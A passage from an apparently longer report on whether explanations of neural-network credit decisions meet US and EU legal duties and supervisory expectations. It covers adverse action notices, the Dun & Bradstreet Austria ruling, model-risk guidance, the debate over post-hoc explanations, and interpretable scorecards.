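When a lender gives "recent late payments" as its reason for refusing an applicant, it could be describing how its own network scored the applicant, what most equally accurate networks would have relied on, or why similar borrowers fail to repay. US and EU law both require the reason to match the procedure the lender actually used, but they differ in how much the lender must reveal about it.

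### What US lenders must disclose

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits US creditors from discriminating on grounds such as race, sex, age or marital status. Congress added the adverse action notice requirement in 1976, and the detailed rules are in Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) administers. A creditor must notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, from America's Credit Unions, explains that a lender can't simply cite its internal policies or a failure to reach the qualifying score.

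The CFPB's official commentary interpreting the duty, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires that the reasons "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender that uses a scoring system may give only factors the system scored, and may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. It must give the actual reason, such as "age of automobile" in the CFPB's example, even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to creditworthiness.

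The notice therefore has to be true only of the lender's decision. If a network raised an applicant's estimated probability of default because their car was old, "age of automobile" is the right reason to give, even if old cars have never caused a default. A more plausible reason would be inaccurate if it played no part in the decision. Shanklin and colleagues read these rules as legally requiring the reasons to be faithful to the model.

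On that reading, some post-hoc explanations are unsuitable for notices. If a surrogate relies on card balances but the network has no input for them, a notice that gives them as a reason is inaccurate, however high the surrogate's fidelity. Observational Shapley values create a similar risk because they can assign importance to an input the model does not use.

Some credit decisions combine a model with human judgment. Suppose a bank automatically refuses anyone with a default probability above 12% and sends applicants between 8% and 12% to a loan officer. The CFPB's rules for combined systems would apply as follows.

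| Applicant's default probability | What happened | Where the reasons must come from |
|---|---|---|
| 18% | The bank refused automatically | The network |
| 10% | The officer reviewed the case and refused | The network and the officer's review |
| 5% | The applicant passed the network, but an officer refused after a separate review | The officer's review |

A list of SHAP values could be a perfectly faithful explanation of the network and still be the wrong notice to send the applicant at 5%.

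Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a lender that used a credit score in the refusal must also tell the applicant the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if recent inquiries are one of them. These factors explain the score, which may come from a credit bureau's model, and the CFPB does not accept them as a substitute for the lender's own reasons. The same letter can therefore contain both the lender's reasons and a list of factors that are true of a different model.

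The CFPB applied these rules to AI in two circulars. In 2022, it confirmed that lenders who use complex algorithms owe applicants the same accurate reasons as any other lender. In the 2023 circular, later published in the Federal Register (CFPB, 2024), it told lenders not to rely on the checklist in its sample forms if the listed reasons did not specifically and accurately describe the refusal.

The CFPB withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with 65 other guidance documents. Its notice, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), gives general reasons, such as reducing compliance burdens and enforcement, and does not criticise either circular. The CFPB described the withdrawals as "not necessarily final", but it will not enforce or rely on the guidance during its review.

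The duty did not depend on the circulars. The commentary is still in force, and under the Federal Reserve's parallel version of Regulation B (reproduced by CustomsMobile), a lender also does not satisfy the requirement by ticking checklist reasons that are not "the factors actually used". The National Consumer Law Center, a US advocacy group, argues that lawyers can still use the withdrawn guidance in court (NCLC, 2025). The withdrawal mainly makes the CFPB less likely to act against a lender whose reasons are inaccurate.

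### Two lawful lists for one refusal

For a network with hundreds of inputs, the rule that reasons must come from factors "actually scored" excludes very little, because the network scores all of them. The main difficulty is deciding which factors are the principal ones. Regulation B does not prescribe a method, but the CFPB gives two examples. Both find the factors on which the applicant's points fall furthest below an average. One uses the average for applicants at or slightly above the pass mark, and the other uses the average for all applicants.

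The two averages can produce different reasons. In this example, the pass mark is 100 and the applicant scores 65.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average at or just above the pass mark | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of credit history | 15 | 35 | 20 | 40 | 25 |
| Card use | 20 | 26 | 6 | 50 | 30 |
| Payment record | 30 | 42 | 12 | 45 | 15 |
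| Total | 65 | 103 | 38 | 135 | 70 |

If the lender reports two reasons, it will give credit history and payment record when it compares the applicant with people who narrowly passed, but card use and credit history when it compares the applicant with all applicants. The CFPB accepts both methods, so the lender can lawfully give either pair of reasons for the same refusal by the same model.

Card use has the largest shortfall in one comparison and the smallest in the other, so the lender's choice of method determines whether it is a principal reason. Here the lender could avoid the problem by listing all three factors. This would not work for a model with hundreds of inputs, because the CFPB considers more than four reasons unlikely to help the applicant.

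Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference profile near the approval limit, citing the CFPB's example of comparing the applicant with people who narrowly passed. The CFPB's other example weakens this legal argument because it also lets a lender compare the applicant with all applicants. Shanklin and colleagues' argument from the purpose of the notice does not have this weakness.

A lender may also use any other method whose results are "substantially similar" to those of either example. This condition is easy to apply to a scorecard, where the score is a sum of separate points, $f(x)=\sum_k f_k(x_k)$. The shortfall on factor $k$ is then

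$$\bar f_k-f_k(x_k)$$

where $\bar f_k$ is the comparison group's average points for that factor. An interventional Shapley value computed against the same group has exactly this size, with the opposite sign. The average rise in score when the lender replaces only factor $k$ with the group members' values is also the same. On a scorecard, the CFPB's method, the Shapley ranking and the ranking by single corrections all agree.

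In a neural network, a factor has no fixed number of points, because its effect can depend on the other factors. A lender therefore cannot carry out the CFPB's calculation as written. The two substitutes can disagree, as they did when a short credit history and high card use mattered only together. Both match the CFPB's method on a scorecard, so a lender could defend either as its natural extension. The regulation therefore does not settle whether the Shapley ranking that Nair and colleagues proposed at Wells Fargo is the right one for a network.

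### Accurate reasons that do not help

Congress had more than one purpose for these notices. According to the legislative history that Shanklin and colleagues cite, lenders who have to explain their decisions are less likely to discriminate. This works only if the stated reasons are faithful, since a lender could otherwise refuse someone because of race and give a harmless reason. Congress also meant the notices to show applicants where they fell short, so that they can improve their chances or correct errors in their records.

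Applicants who want to improve their chances of approval need to know which factors counted against them and how. But the CFPB does not require lenders to explain how or why a factor did so. A notice may give "length of residence" as a reason without saying that the period was too short.

In the two-flag example, a notice could accurately give the same two reasons under models A, B and C, but paying down the cards would lead to approval only under A and B. Such a notice can satisfy the text of the regulation and still leave the applicant unable to tell whether paying down the cards will be enough.

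Leaving the direction of a reason out of the letter prevents a language model from reversing it. The lender still has to check that each listed factor counted against the applicant.

How far the law's purposes should affect its interpretation is open to dispute. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the educational purpose favours telling applicants about the factors whose correction would help most. A lender could reply that it need not even explain how card use counted, so it has no duty to predict what would happen after a repayment. The lender has the stronger case on that point, but its case is weaker on which factors to list. The CFPB defines "principal" only through examples designed for scorecards, so an interpreter has to look elsewhere for the meaning, and the purpose of the notice is an obvious place.

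Colorado will give applicants another way to find errors. From 1 January 2027, banks in the state must disclose their use of AI, show customers all the data the AI used to refuse a loan, and let them correct mistakes, as Crosman reports in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (2026). The state's definition of financial services also includes loan servicing and debt collection, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026).

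Access to the data can help even when the explanation is poor. An applicant who could see the data might spot a misreported card balance even if the notice did not mention card use. But even with correct data, the applicant would not know from the data alone how the model used them.

### When an equally good model would give other reasons

Suppose the lender uses network C and the main reason for the refusal is late payments, but with an equally accurate network A it would have been debt. A notice that cites late payments is still lawful, because the regulation concerns the factors that the creditor actually considered or scored, and the lender did not use network A. Brunet and colleagues' finding that retraining often changes the top three reasons is therefore not evidence that lenders are sending unlawful notices.

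In practice, a bank has to record which version of its model made each decision, and either keep that version or compute the reasons at the time of the decision. If it refuses someone in March, retrains its network in April and then computes the reasons with the new version, it may send reasons that are true of the new network but not of the one used for the decision.

Until 2026, equally good models had a different role under Regulation B's ban on discrimination. Under a doctrine called the effects test, a practice that disproportionately harmed a protected group could be unlawful even if the lender did not intend to discriminate. The lender could defend the practice by showing that it met a legitimate business need that less harmful means could not reasonably meet as well. An equally accurate model with a smaller gap between groups could be such a means, so someone challenging the lender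 could use it as evidence.

The CFPB removed the effects test in a rule that took effect on 21 July 2026. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* quotes the new text: "The Act does not provide that the 'effects test' applies". The CFPB now regards neutral criteria as discriminatory only if they stand in for a protected characteristic and the lender designed or applied them intending to favour or disadvantage people on that basis. NCLC lists the adverse action notice among the provisions the rule did not change.

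The CFPB expects the rule to reduce lenders' costs, according to the US Government Accountability Office's report *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026). The CFPB acknowledged that some consumers may have less legal protection or find it harder to get credit.

Two lawsuits challenge the change. The National Fair Housing Alliance has asked a federal court in Washington to overturn the rule. The National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community development groups filed the other on 29 October 2026, as Rouzer reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026). NCLC represents the plaintiffs in the Massachusetts case, so it is not a neutral source on the law. It argues that the Fair Housing Act still allows claims based on effects in mortgage lending, and that some state laws allow them for other loans.

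Now that the CFPB requires intent, a lender's reason for choosing a model may matter more, but the notice does not cover it. A lender might have two equally accurate networks and choose one because it refuses more members of a particular group. Every notice could then accurately list the factors that network scored, even though the lender discriminated by choosing it.

Someone who gave most weight to deterring discrimination could argue that "factors actually considered" should include that choice. The commentary gives this reading little support, because for scoring systems it limits the reasons to factors the system scored. The applicant would have to bring a discrimination claim and find evidence elsewhere. The same gap arises when a lender uses an input closely correlated with race, because the applicant may learn nothing about race from a notice that correctly names that input.

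### The European right to an explanation

In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain fully automated decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case about a €10-a-month mobile phone contract, the Court of Justice of the European Union settled much of what this phrase means.

The operator refused a customer, CK, because the credit reference firm Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as not creditworthy in an automated assessment. When CK asked how it had reached her score, the firm answered that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The information it sent her also showed that her credit standing was very good. In 2019 an Austrian court held the explanation insufficient, but the Vienna authorities declined to enforce that decision. CK challenged them, and a Vienna court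 asked the Court of Justice what the firm had to disclose.

The Vienna court saw clear indications that the firm's information was contrary to the facts. If it was, the scoring procedure explained to CK was not the one that had led to her refusal. The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied". If the two results differed, the firm would have to explain how it had reached the unfavourable one. As in the US, a firm cannot meet its duty to explain by describing another model, however accurate that model is.

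The Court also held that a firm cannot comply by disclosing a complex formula or describing every step, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. Nor can the firm refuse to explain a decision because the model is complex. For a neural network, the law therefore requires a simplified explanation, and the firm has to decide what to leave out.

The EU right is meant to let people express their views and contest the decision. The Court suggested that, for credit profiling, a national court could accept as sufficient an explanation of how far different data would have changed the result. Under model C, the applicant could learn from such an explanation that the lender would have refused the loan even without the high card use, a fact that a US notice can leave out.

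But the Court said only that a national court could accept this kind of explanation. It didn't settle which changes the firm must describe, so a bank might choose the ones that suit it. The explanation would also hide some differences between models. Under both A and B, the lender would approve the applicant if either flag were removed, so both models could receive the same explanation, even though A adds the flags separately and B counts them only together.

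The judgment can therefore support two readings of what an explanation must match. On a strict reading, an explanation that fits both A and B does not describe the "principles actually applied", because the models combine the flags by different principles. On a lenient reading, the person only needs to understand which data the firm used and how a change in that data would have affected the result. The Court's rejection of lengthy technical descriptions favours the lenient reading, but its statement that people have a right to understand both the mechanism and the result gives some support to the strict one.

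The applicant also needs a way to tell whether the explanation is true. An expert in the Vienna proceedings recommended giving CK her data, the formula, her value for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also recommended giving her a list of scores calculated by the same rule during the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the firm's account. The Vienna court feared that firms could provide false information without such a check.

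The Court of Justice did not give CK an automatic right to all of this. If a firm believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's personal data, it must give that information to the competent authority or court, which decides how much the applicant may see. The Court also ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access when granting it would reveal a trade secret. A refused applicant may therefore have to rely on an authority or court to compare the explanation with the model.

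The EU's AI Act creates a separate right to an explanation of significant decisions based on the output of certain high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness. The firm must explain the system's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision itself. This right can apply even when a loan officer makes the final decision, so a faithful list of the network's inputs may not be enough if it leaves out how the officer used the score. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. The EU has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems such as credit scoring to December 2027.

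## Can explanations hold a bank to account for its model?

A bank is accountable for its model when someone has to answer for what the model does, using evidence that another party can check. A refused applicant usually cannot check the lender's reasons, but validators, supervisors, auditors and courts are better placed to do so.

When a bank explains its model's decisions, the explanation comes from the party being examined. An auditor checks a company's profit figure against invoices and bank records rather than taking the managers' word for it. Similarly, a bank's statement that late payments were the main reason for a decision is useful evidence about its model only if someone could find out if it were false.

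### What supervisors ask for

In the United States, the Federal Reserve and two other banking agencies replaced their main guidance on models, SR 11-7, on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, covers statistical models and most machine learning, but excludes generative AI, which produces content such as text, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. It therefore covers a lender's neural network for credit decisions but not a language model that writes the refusal letters. For the excluded tools, the agencies say only that a bank's own risk management should guide its controls.

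The guidance calls for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective experts. These experts need enough knowledge to find faults, enough independence to report them, and enough influence in the bank to get them fixed. They check whether the model's design is sound and compare its outputs with actual outcomes.

The agencies mention explanations only in the part of the guidance about design. They accept that evaluating a model's theory may be impractical, and suggest alternatives "such as interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models". A neural network for credit has little theory to evaluate, so a validator would probably use one of these alternatives. But the agencies do not say which measures are good enough or how to test their faithfulness. A bank that chose benchmarking could apparently follow the guidance without explaining any of the model's decisions.

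Supervisors cannot enforce the guidance either. The agencies say they will not criticise a bank for departing from it, although they can still act against violations of law or unsafe practices that result from poor model management. They expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, withdrew its handbook on model risk and its 1997 guidance on credit scoring at the same time (OCC, *Model Risk Management*, 2026). The handbook had been more specific about explanations. According to the Bank for International Settlements' Financial Stability Institute (FSI), the handbook called for a judgement on whether a hard-to-evaluate model was explainable enough for its use. The agencies plan to ask for information on how banks use AI, including generative and agentic AI.

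Canada's banking supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), has gone further with *Guideline E-23*, which takes effect on 1 May 2027. The guideline applies to all federally regulated financial institutions and does not exclude generative AI. It states that "institutions are accountable for their use of models". A bank must set its own explainability requirements, which can depend on the model's purpose, its autonomy and its effect on customers. A reviewer independent of the developers then assesses whether the model is explainable enough for its intended use.

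OSFI says in a letter about the final version of its *Guideline E-23* that it added guidance on explainability because stakeholders had asked for it. But the guideline doesn't require a test of faithfulness. A reviewer could judge a model explainable enough because its explanations were clear and plausible, even if they misdescribed the model.

British supervisors have put more emphasis on who is accountable for the system as a whole. Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board suggest that keeping overall accountability matters more than having a "human in the loop", a person who reviews a system's decisions as it makes them. The Financial Stability Board is an international body that monitors the financial system. There is a good argument for this view in lending, because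 a loan officer who reviews a hundred refusals a day may see little beyond the scores and the explanations, and so is likely to accept an explanation that is plausible but wrong.

An executive who answers for the whole system still needs evidence that it works. In October 2026, the UK's conduct regulator, the FCA, published *AI in financial services* (2026), which gives examples of good and poor practice from its supervision and from live tests of AI. The lawyer Rundle (2026), in *BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, objects that these findings do little to clarify what the regulator expects, and sees a gap in the accountability of senior managers. If he is right, executives know they must answer for a model but don't know what evidence would be enough.

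The FSI paper, whose four authors write in a personal capacity, is the most explicit about what could make up for a poor explanation. They say supervisors want explanations so they can judge whether a model's outputs are appropriate and hold firms accountable. But they warn that explanation methods can misrepresent a model or give very different results after a small change in the data, and that there is no universally accepted measure of an explanation's correctness. They also point out an irony in the usual approach of applying the strictest requirements to the riskiest models. Explanations then matter most for complex models that are hard to explain, because those models tend to get a high risk rating.

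They suggest that supervisors could allow a complex model that falls somewhat short of the explainability standard if it clearly and significantly outperforms simpler ones. The bank would have to justify the extra complexity by comparing the models under various conditions. It would also need safeguards, such as frequent stability tests (some by third parties), continuous monitoring, human oversight and an automatic way to stop the model in extreme conditions. If a model determines how much capital a bank must hold, supervisors could restrict its use to certain exposures or set a stricter minimum for that capital.

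Most of these safeguards concern how the model behaves, so under the proposal, other kinds of evidence can partly replace explanations. Some critics think explanations deserve even less weight.

### When the bank chooses the explanation

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes between cooperative and adversarial situations. The provider and recipient of an explanation want the same thing in a cooperative situation, such as when a team looks for faults in its own model, but their interests conflict in an adversarial one. For example, an applicant who suspects discrimination might use a bank's explanation to challenge a refusal, so the bank has an incentive to give an explanation that is hard to contest.

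The bank can influence an explanation by choosing the explanation method, its settings, the reference data or the model itself. Using a common type of black-box model on the German Credit dataset, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each applicant. When they generated counterfactuals for a typical applicant using boosted trees, fewer than half also worked for a logistic regression that had made the same decision.

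Honest lenders face the same choices, but a lender with something to hide can try several defensible combinations and send the least damaging explanation. It doesn't have to falsify anything, and a reader can't tell from the explanation that the lender rejected others. A simple explanation can also match an unfair model closely while making it look fairer than it is. High fidelity is therefore not evidence that the model is fair, and a supervisor has to directly measure how the model treats each group.

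Explanations also can't show whether a model is any good. Bordt and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise breast cancer with 96% accuracy, then trained it again on randomly assigned diagnoses. The SHAP explanations of the two versions were hard to tell apart. Both sets may have been faithful, but a reader would need test results to know that one of the models was useless.

They argue that an examiner must be able to run a bank's model to check that an explanation has anything to do with it. But an examiner who can run the model doesn't need the bank's explanation, because they can test the model's decisions directly on independently chosen data. Access to the source code and training data would expose outright manipulation, but it would not help the examiner argue that one reasonable reference group or network design was the wrong choice.

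The first half of the dilemma is hard to dispute, but the second half is overstated. Sometimes an examiner needs to know whether the bank told its customers the truth, which requires examining the explanation itself. Suppose a bank's letters tell customers that high card use counted against them, but the examiner finds that changing card use never affects the model's output. The model may be fair, but tests of its decisions alone would not reveal that the letters were false.

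Bordt and colleagues also argue that nobody can identify the correct explanation, because a complicated model has no unique true reason for a decision. This is a fair objection to a phrase like "the main reason", which can mean several things, but it is less convincing against a specific claim. For example, running each model once is enough to show that "With debt payments at 20% of income, the bank would have approved the loan" is true of network A and false of network B. A bank can still mislead by choosing which true claims to make, but fixing the type of claim and the settings in advance would limit that danger.

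Interests can also conflict within a bank. The US agencies warn that the incentives of a bank's developers and validators may not match. A developer who wants to launch a model has a reason to show the validator a reassuring explanation, so the validator should choose the explanation settings independently instead of accepting the developer's. A bank and an applicant, on the other hand, can share an interest. For example, both may want to correct a misrecorded card balance.

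### Whose reasons are they?

Another objection applies even if the bank is honest. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, argue that post-hoc explanations do not give the actual reasons for a decision, and call them "insincere-by-design". The network makes the decision, but the applicant receives reasons taken from a surrogate.

Philosophers who defend post-hoc explanations accept that insincere reasons can cause trouble. Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, describe a manager who cites cost when rejecting a proposal but is really worried about how the change would affect the manager's own role. Cost may be a good reason to reject the proposal, but an employee who finds the money will still be turned down.

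On this view, making a surrogate more accurate doesn't solve the problem, because it can match the network's decisions while relying on different inputs. Babic and Cohen add that the two models can't agree on all possible applications, because then they would be the same function. They also think the problem extends to blame. To blame someone for a decision, we usually need to know why they made it, and we can't learn that from a surrogate's reasons.

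The argument is strong against LIME and other surrogates. In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) also apply it to SHAP, which they regard as another simple approximation made after the decision. But Baseline Shapley values and counterfactuals come from running the bank's own network, without a second model that imitates it.

Being incomplete does not make such explanations false. If a reader mistakes one for a full account of the decision, the fault lies in how the bank presents it or how the reader understands it.

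The objection about blame is harder to answer, because even an exact description of a network reveals little about anyone's motives. People at the bank decided what the network should predict, which inputs it could use, where to set the threshold and which of several candidate models to adopt. A list of attributions would not show whether any of these choices had a discriminatory motive. An investigator would have to look at the rejected candidates, the test results the managers saw and the record of who approved the model.

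### Explanations that help find errors

The best evidence that explanations improve decisions comes from cooperative settings. Hatherley and colleagues cite a study of radiologists who used AI to look for lung lesions in chest X-rays. The radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate when the system also marked the parts of the image that had most influenced its answer. The explanations made them more likely to follow the system when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. Hatherley and colleagues also cite a study in which explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change if its input changed.

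Hatherley and colleagues also argue that critics hold software to a higher standard than people. Experts' explanations can be biased and often don't reproduce how they reached a judgement, yet other people find them useful. Hatherley and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence on software explanations is mixed. In some experiments, explanations did not stop people from relying too heavily on a system, or made them rely on it more. In others, people performed worse with explanations than without them.

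The radiologists could compare the marked areas with their own knowledge of what a lesion looks like. A validator at a bank can do something similar if, for instance, an explanation indicates that past-due accounts lowered an applicant's estimated risk. The cause could be a coding error, a peculiarity of the data or a fault in the explanation, and the validator can find out by running the model on altered applications. A false lead wastes some time, but nobody loses a loan because of it. Bordt and colleagues agree that explanations are useful for finding such faults.

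Loan officers may benefit less from explanations than radiologists do. Nobody can tell from an application whether the borrower will default, and the outcome may take years to appear. Officers therefore have few chances to learn which explanations signal a bad prediction. Explanations also help least with errors that look sensible, because a validator has no reason to investigate them.

### Judging the model by its results

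If nobody can explain a model well, perhaps the bank can justify using it in another way. Babic and colleagues point out that doctors have prescribed paracetamol for decades without a complete account of how it relieves pain. People trust the drug because of clinical trials and the institutions that oversee them. By contrast, a transparent rule for allocating donated organs could lower a patient's chances because they drove a red sports car, and understanding that rule would give people less reason to trust it.

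Babic and colleagues base their argument on a distinction between motivating reasons, which move someone to act, and normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. A US appeals judge reviews whether the reasons in a trial judge's opinion are sound, and doesn't usually try to discover what moved the trial judge. Babic and colleagues think people affected by an algorithm, including loan applicants, should likewise have a right to a justification instead of an explanation. The justification could rest on a fair procedure, a fair distribution of benefits and harms, or both. They conclude that a reliable and justifiable model deserves trust even if nobody can explain it.

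A lender can get part of this evidence by comparing predicted and actual defaults. Suppose a bank refuses every applicant whose predicted chance of default is above 10%, and has followed 5,000 approved borrowers until their loans ended.

| Predicted default probability | Borrowers | Defaults predicted | Defaults observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 4% | 3,000 | 60 | 58 |
| 4% to 8% | 1,600 | 96 | 101 |
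| 8% to 10% | 400 | 36 | 60 |
| Above 10% | 0 | – | Unknown |

The network predicts well for most borrowers but badly underestimates the risk of those near the limit. If borrowers default independently, 24 more defaults than predicted in that group is very unlikely to be chance. A faithful explanation of each decision would not have revealed this underestimate.

The empty last row seriously weakens the comparison with medicine. In a drug trial, researchers assign the treatment at random, so they can compare similar people with and without it. A lender usually has no such evidence about refused applicants, who are the people it owes a justification. It could approve a small random sample of applicants above the limit and follow their repayments, but it would have to accept some extra losses.

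Good overall results also can't show that the bank treated a particular person correctly. A refusal based on a misrecorded card balance is a mistake even if the model is accurate and fair, and a list of reasons might help the applicant find the error. Lenders must by law give applicants the true reasons for a refusal, whether or not the model is justified, and overall results can't show whether the reasons in a letter are true. To justify using a model, tested outcomes are better evidence than explanations, but they can't replace explanations of individual refusals.

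### What an outside checker needs

A supervisor or auditor cannot check both the model and the bank's explanations from the applicant's letter alone.

| What the checker needs | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Query access (the ability to run the model on any application) | Testing the bank's claims and trying changes that the bank did not mention |
| The exact model version, with its data preparation and threshold | Reproducing the original decision |
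| The applicant's data as the model received them | Separating errors in the data from errors in the model |
| The explanation settings, including the reference profile, output scale, factor groups and random seed | Reproducing the reasons and seeing whether other reasonable settings would change them |
| Outcome data, including results for different groups | Testing whether the model predicts well and whom its errors affect |

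Network A refused the applicant at 18%, and the letter cites debt payments first and late payments second. The checker runs the stored version of the network on the stored application. If the result is not 18%, the bank has supplied the wrong version or the wrong data. The checker then recomputes the attributions with the recorded reference profile and gets 7.5 points for debt payments and 6.5 for late payments, which matches the order in the letter.

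So far the checker has confirmed only that the bank followed its own procedure. Another reference profile could make late payments the main reason, so the bank should be able to explain why it chose this one. The checker then reduces the debt payments to 20% of income, which leads to approval under network A but would not under network B. Query access lets the checker detect this difference, which does not show in the networks' identical attributions.

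A bank whose interests conflict with the checker's might supply a different model from the one it used. One safeguard is to rerun a random sample of past decisions. If the substitute would decide a share $d$ of cases differently, the chance that it reproduces all $n$ decisions in the sample is

$$(1-d)^n$$

A substitute that differs in 5% of cases has about a 1 in 28,000 chance of passing a test of 200 decisions. If it differs in only 1%, the chance is 13%, and the checker would need about 500 decisions to bring it below 1%. Comparing exact default probabilities would expose a substitute sooner, since two networks rarely give identical numbers. The test works only if the bank can't alter the record of past decisions. Letters already sent to applicants help because the bank can't change them.

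Query access is also limited because, when a model has hundreds of inputs, a checker can try only a tiny share of the possible combinations and has to decide which ones matter. The bank's explanations can suggest where to start, but a checker who looks only there will miss whatever the bank left out. Bordt and colleagues therefore insist that checkers design their own tests. They also caution that researchers don't yet know how many of the legally relevant questions checkers can answer with query access.

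Existing guidance covers only some of these needs. For any model with more than negligible risk, OSFI requires a bank to record the version, the date it came into use, the data sources, the known limitations, and who reviewed and approved it. The bank should also keep retired models for a set period. These records would help a checker identify the model and the people responsible for it. But OSFI's minimum list doesn't include the explanation settings or the data behind each decision, so a bank could keep every required record and still be unable to reproduce a letter. The US agencies largely let the bank decide what such records contain.

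Models that update themselves make the record harder to keep. The FSI paper notes that it is unclear what counts as a change to such a model. If a network adjusts its weights every night, anyone checking a refusal needs the weights from that day, even if the bank considers it the same model all year.

Many banks buy models they can't fully inspect. In a 2024 survey of UK financial firms, cited by the FSI, half the respondents said they only partly understood the AI technologies they used, because these came from third parties. Supervisors disagree about how banks should treat such models. Japan's financial regulator accepts that a bank may have to validate one using the best information available, while the central bank of the United Arab Emirates says a bank must not consider a model fit for purpose unless it fully understands the model.

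The US agencies recognise that a vendor may withhold its code, data or methods, but they still expect the bank to understand the model's design and test its performance. A bank can give a checker only what its contract lets it obtain. Before signing, it therefore needs to secure the right to run past versions of the model, because a vendor has little reason to grant that right after one of the bank's customers has complained.

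## Would simpler models or steadier explanations solve the problem?

A lender that doubts its explanations can replace its network with a model simple enough to read, or keep the network and try to make the explanations depend less on arbitrary choices. None of the remedies addresses all three ways models and explanations fail to match one to one.

| Remedy | One explanation fits several models | One model receives several explanations | Equally good models give different reasons |
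|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretable model | Solved for anyone who can see the whole model | Reduced mainly to the choice of comparison applicants | Remains |
| Constrained network | Remains | Remains | Contradictions become rarer, but the main reason can still differ |
| Averaging or reconciling models | Remains | Remains | Reduced if the lender uses the combined model |
| Reporting only agreed reasons | Remains | Remains | Solved by saying less |
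| Recourse that works across models | No longer affects the advice | Remains | Solved for the advice, within the models covered |

### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models rather than explanations of complex ones. If an explanation matched a network in every case, the lender could discard the network and use the explanation as its model. An explanation that matches the network for only 90% of applicants is wrong for the other 10%, and a reader can't tell which applicants those are.

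Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, with race as one of the inputs, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin objects that COMPAS may not use race at all. Its scores could seem to depend on race because it uses age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. Complex models also leave more room for data-entry errors. COMPAS needs more than 130 factors, and if people mistype 1% of them, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error.

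The argument about faithfulness, like Babic and Cohen's objection, is strongest against surrogates, so a lender could accept Rudin's premise and still send accurate counterfactuals. If interpretable models predict at least as well as neural networks, however, a lender has little reason to accept any risk of an unfaithful explanation.

Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for data in tables with meaningful inputs. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. The team gained more by reading the results, finding errors in the data and starting again. Rudin thinks complex models survive partly because companies can't easily charge for simple rules that anyone can copy. COMPAS, for example, is about as accurate as three rules based on age and past crimes.

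### How scorecards and additive models work

In an additive model, each input makes its own contribution to the log-odds of default:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta_0+f_1(x_1)+f_2(x_2)+\dots+f_n(x_n)$$

Here $p$ is the default probability, $\beta_0$ is a constant, and each $f_j$ depends on one input only. In a traditional scorecard, developers divide each input into bands and look up a value for the applicant's band. Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire (2026), in *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations*, give the usual formula for this value, the weight of evidence:

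$$\mathrm{WoE}_k=\ln\left(\frac{g_k/G}{b_k/B}\right)$$

In band $k$, $g_k$ borrowers repaid and $b_k$ defaulted, out of totals $G$ and $B$. Suppose 10,000 past borrowers repaid and 1,000 defaulted. Card use was above 80% for 1,000 of those who repaid and 300 of those who defaulted, so the weight of evidence for that band is $\ln(0.1/0.3)=-1.10$. Card use was below 30% for 6,000 of those who repaid and 300 of those who defaulted, which gives $\ln(0.6/0.3)=0.69$.

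A logistic regression then multiplies these values by a coefficient. If the coefficient is −1, moving from the top band to the bottom lowers the log-odds of default by 1.79, which divides the odds by six. A default probability of 18% would drop to about 3.5%. The odds fall by the same factor for every applicant who makes that move, so a validator can use the scorecard alone to work out the effect of any change.

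More flexible additive models replace the bands with curves. Schwartz, Wang and Fang (2025) tested one such model, the Explainable Boosting Machine, in *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring*. It fits a small decision tree using one input, then fits another to the remaining errors using the next input. It cycles through the inputs many times in small steps, then adds up each input's trees into a single curve that the bank can plot.

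The Explainable Boosting Machine can also include terms for pairs of inputs, but these are harder to interpret. One pair term implied that people with high incomes and small loans were more likely to default than people with low incomes and large loans. Schwartz and colleagues found that nine pair terms improved their performance measures by at most 0.4%, so a lender with similar data could leave them out.

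### The cost in accuracy

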